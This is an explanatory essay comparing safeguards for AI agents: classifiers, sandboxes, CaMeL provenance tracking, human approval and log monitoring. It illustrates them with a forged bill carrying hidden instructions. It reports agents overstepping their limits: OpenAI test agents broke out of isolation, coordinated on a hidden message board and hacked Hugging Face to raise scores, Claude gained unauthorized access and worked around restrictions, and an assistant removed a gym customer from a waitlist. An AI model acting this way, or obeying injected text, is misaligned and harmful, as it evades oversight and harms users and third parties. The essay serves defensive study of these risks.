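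A classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, can also screen the agent's actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends tool calls to such a classifier before they run. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

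In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut successful attacks from about 137 of 720 to 42.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of an earlier version, using 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, many of them file edits that never reached the classifier.

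The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Apollo's attacks were malicious by design, whereas the outside test depended on the limits of the user's permission. A classifier can often recognise an attempt to steal data, but without a written grant it has to infer how far Nora's permission extends.

Classifiers also cost money and cause interruptions. Auto mode uses extra tokens for each tool call, although Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for them. At Gusto, a software company that uses it, about 10% of sessions included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but does not report how many refusals were mistakes.

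### Isolating the agent's machine

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't depend on inferring the agent's purpose. It works the whole time the agent runs and limits damage from code the agent writes for itself, which a rule about named tools may not cover.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A configuration mistake can leave a gap that nobody notices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach outside systems it should not have. But the review did find several misconfigurations that models had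 used.

Isolation also works poorly for an assistant that has to deal with the outside world. Nora's agent needs access to her mailbox and her bank, and a sandbox that allows this access doesn't prevent the agent from misusing it.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design, deals with this by tracking the data. A model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls, written in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the sources of the data allow it to go to that tool.

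Suppose Nora asks for her bank statements to be summarised and emailed to her. The interpreter running the program tracks that the summary came from her bank and the address from her, so it allows the email. If the address had come from a message in her inbox, a rule could block the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send out private data in a plausible-looking message.

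CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model whose inner workings it can't see. It is harder to use than a filter, because someone must specify which sources may supply which arguments, and the agent must express its work as a program. Attacks on ToolFence, which has simpler checks on the origin of arguments, succeeded far more often when those checks were absent, which suggests that the effort is worthwhile.

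*Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the choice of Python makes it hard to guarantee where information ends up, because of features such as exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong. For example, a program might try to pay Nora's landlord and, if she has too little money, send an apology instead. The apology contains no figure from her account, but it reveals that her balance is low. The paper recommends a stricter language in which software could check such flows before the program runs.

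### Asking a person each time

Human approval leaves the decision to someone who knows what she wants. Like a policy gate, it applies just before the action, but it needs no rules. However, it requires her attention. Earlier warnings about consent fatigue included no figures, but Anthropic has since published some for Claude Code.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. To test users' judgment more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

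The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so Nora might pay more attention when her own money is at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. Even so, the gap is large, and users' settings support the same conclusion. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

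People consider larger requests more carefully. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Nora might therefore do better to review the month's payments as one list than to confirm them one at a time.

### Looking at the record afterwards

Monitoring means letting the agent act and checking the log for problems afterward. It doesn't block legitimate work, and it can find problems that nobody thought to forbid. But it detects irreversible actions too late, and it requires storing and searching a lot of text, much of it private.

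*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In August, the company found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for closer reading by Claude, which found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

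The wider search is good evidence that such cases were rare. But the fourth one went unnoticed for about seven months, and a thief could empty an account in a few days.

### One forged bill, every control

Suppose Nora tells her agent to pay the electricity bill in today's email, and the bill is the forged one, which contains hidden instructions to pay the thief and forward her bank statements. Nobody has tested this exact bill, so the answers below follow from how each control works.

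| Control | The payment to the thief | The bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message or delegation token | Allows it, because Nora and her agent are genuine | Allows it |
| Payment rule with account numbers | Stops it | Allows it, unless another rule covers email |
| Training | Usually stops it | Usually stops it |
| Classifier that screens text | Stops it if it recognises the hidden instruction | Stops it if it recognises the hidden instruction |
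| Classifier that screens actions | May stop it, but Nora did ask for a payment | Probably stops it, because she never asked for this |
| Isolation | Allows it, because the agent needs the bank | Allows it, because the agent needs the mailbox |
| CaMeL | Stops it if the rules refuse account numbers taken from email | Stops it if the rules refuse addresses taken from email |
| Nora's approval | Stops it if she compares the account number | Stops it if she reads the request |
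| Monitoring | Too late, though the bank may recover the money | Too late |

A more careful thief would leave out the hidden text and print the new account number on the bill. Training and text screening would then have almost nothing to detect, because Nora asked for the bill to be paid. The account list and CaMeL would still stop the payment, since neither depends on how convincing the bill looks. Like NOMOS, both would also delay a new company's first genuine bill.

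Protecting Nora's bank statements requires a different safeguard. The simplest would be a rule that the agent may never send attachments from her bank to anyone but her.

### When an authorized person orders the harm

The intersection rule would stop the insider who told a patching agent to delete the firewall logs, but it would not stop a member of the privileged IT group who gives the same order, because both that person and the agent have permission and the signature is genuine. Kodathala acknowledges this gap in aiAuthZ, which does not grade an owner's permitted actions by how destructive they are.

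Training might help if the request were plainly malicious. But deleting old logs is routine in many companies, and the model would have to guess whether these logs mattered. Monitoring would not help if the agent deleted the evidence first.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend running agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. The review only helps against an insider if the reviewer is not the person who ordered the deletion, because the insider would then need an accomplice.

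Nora has no colleague to review her orders. If a fraudster persuades her by phone to raise her agent's limit and pay a "safe account", every signature will be valid. Her bank could hold the first large payment to a new payee for a day, which would give her time to change her mind. Auto mode has a similar safeguard for programmers. By default, it blocks sending secrets to outside destinations, even at the user's request. The user can still send them, but has to do so deliberately, by leaving auto mode or running the command herself.

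### When permitted steps add up

Suppose Nora lets her agent read her bank statements and write in a household calendar she shares with her landlord to arrange repairs. She asks the agent to note when the rent is due and whether she can afford it. The agent reads the balance and writes "Rent due on the 1st, only 310 euros left". The agent had permission for both steps, but the landlord now knows how much money she has.

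Muruaga's gateway could refuse the calendar entry if somebody had listed "read statements, then write to calendar" as a forbidden combination. Such lists grow quickly. An agent with 20 tools has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

possible pairs of tools and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most are harmless, but somebody has to decide which ones aren't. A ban on the pair would also stop the agent from noting the due date after it had read a statement, although a date by itself reveals nothing about her balance.

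CaMeL suits this case better because its rules can apply to the data itself. The rule "Nothing from the bank may go where the landlord can read it" covers the calendar, email and any tool that Nora adds later. It still depends on an accurate record of who can read what. If Nora shares the calendar with the landlord after the agent has written the entry, no later check will detect the leak.

Harm is harder to trace when several agents take the steps. In one of the agencies' scenarios, separate agents plan, look up and carry out a payment, and the result is wrong. Each agent works within a narrow scope and keeps only a partial log, so nobody can easily tell which one caused the error. Passing a single reference number along the chain and recording it in every log would not stop the payment, but it would let an investigator put the steps in order.

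### When the action never reaches the gate

A gate controls only the actions that go through it. Several incidents in 2026 showed what capable agents may do when they find another way to act.

In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which the agents were meant to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past both restrictions. They exchanged messages through shared infrastructure and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were mostly looking for ways to get a better score on a very hard test.

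METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

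One of these agents recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A verified chain of delegation would have shown that the second agent had no authority to give it. But the board was outside every official channel, so no enforcement point would have checked the message.

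The other controls did not do much better, partly because OpenAI had not switched them all on. Training worked on some agents, which called the attack unethical and withdrew. Isolation failed even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. The monitors that read models' reasoning during most of OpenAI's internal coding work were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

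An alert also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. For its most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

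Anthropic's four cases had a simpler cause. A partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no connection. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

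Many of these agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a household assistant would misbehave. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But milder misbehavior also occurs in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

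In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case closer to Nora's. An AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, changed the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user had authorized a booking, but not the removal of another customer. A rule on the user's side that allowed the agent to use the gym's site would not have prevented this. The gym's system should have refused, since no member had the right to remove another.

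Attack benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't measure harm that an agent causes without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), treats this harm separately, as a control incident. In a control incident, an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The definition excludes an agent that obeys a forged bill, because the instruction came from an attacker.

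The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test very capable agents. They recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, limiting it to a list of approved destinations, and confining communication between agents to intended channels. Operators should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators who use a policy gate therefore have to test whether an agent can get around it, as well as whether its rules are right.

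### What the agencies recommend together

The broader joint guidance that CISA (2026) released on 1 May treats identity and policy as two of several layers of control. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and be listed in a trusted registry, and they would refuse any agent or key that is not listed. A central decision point should check identity and authorization for every request, and an agent should prove its identity again before each privileged call.

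The agencies attach as much importance to logs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's excessive rights to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitors that compare what agents report with what the systems recorded. Denying an agent write access to the log also prevents it from altering the record of its own actions.

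The remaining layers include isolation, input filters and human approval of actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An operator would be wise to keep the list of such actions short, because Anthropic's testers quickly stopped paying attention.

The guidance is advice from experienced agencies rather than a report of an experiment, and it doesn't estimate how much each layer reduces the risk or how much legitimate work the layers would block together. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Letting Nora's agent open a bank statement would go against that advice, whatever limits she put on its payments.

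A second layer adds less when it fails in the same cases as the first. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, when they should have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, probably because the testers and the classifier both missed some commands that looked harmless. A list of account numbers would add more to a classifier that screens payments, because the list doesn't depend on how a payment looks.
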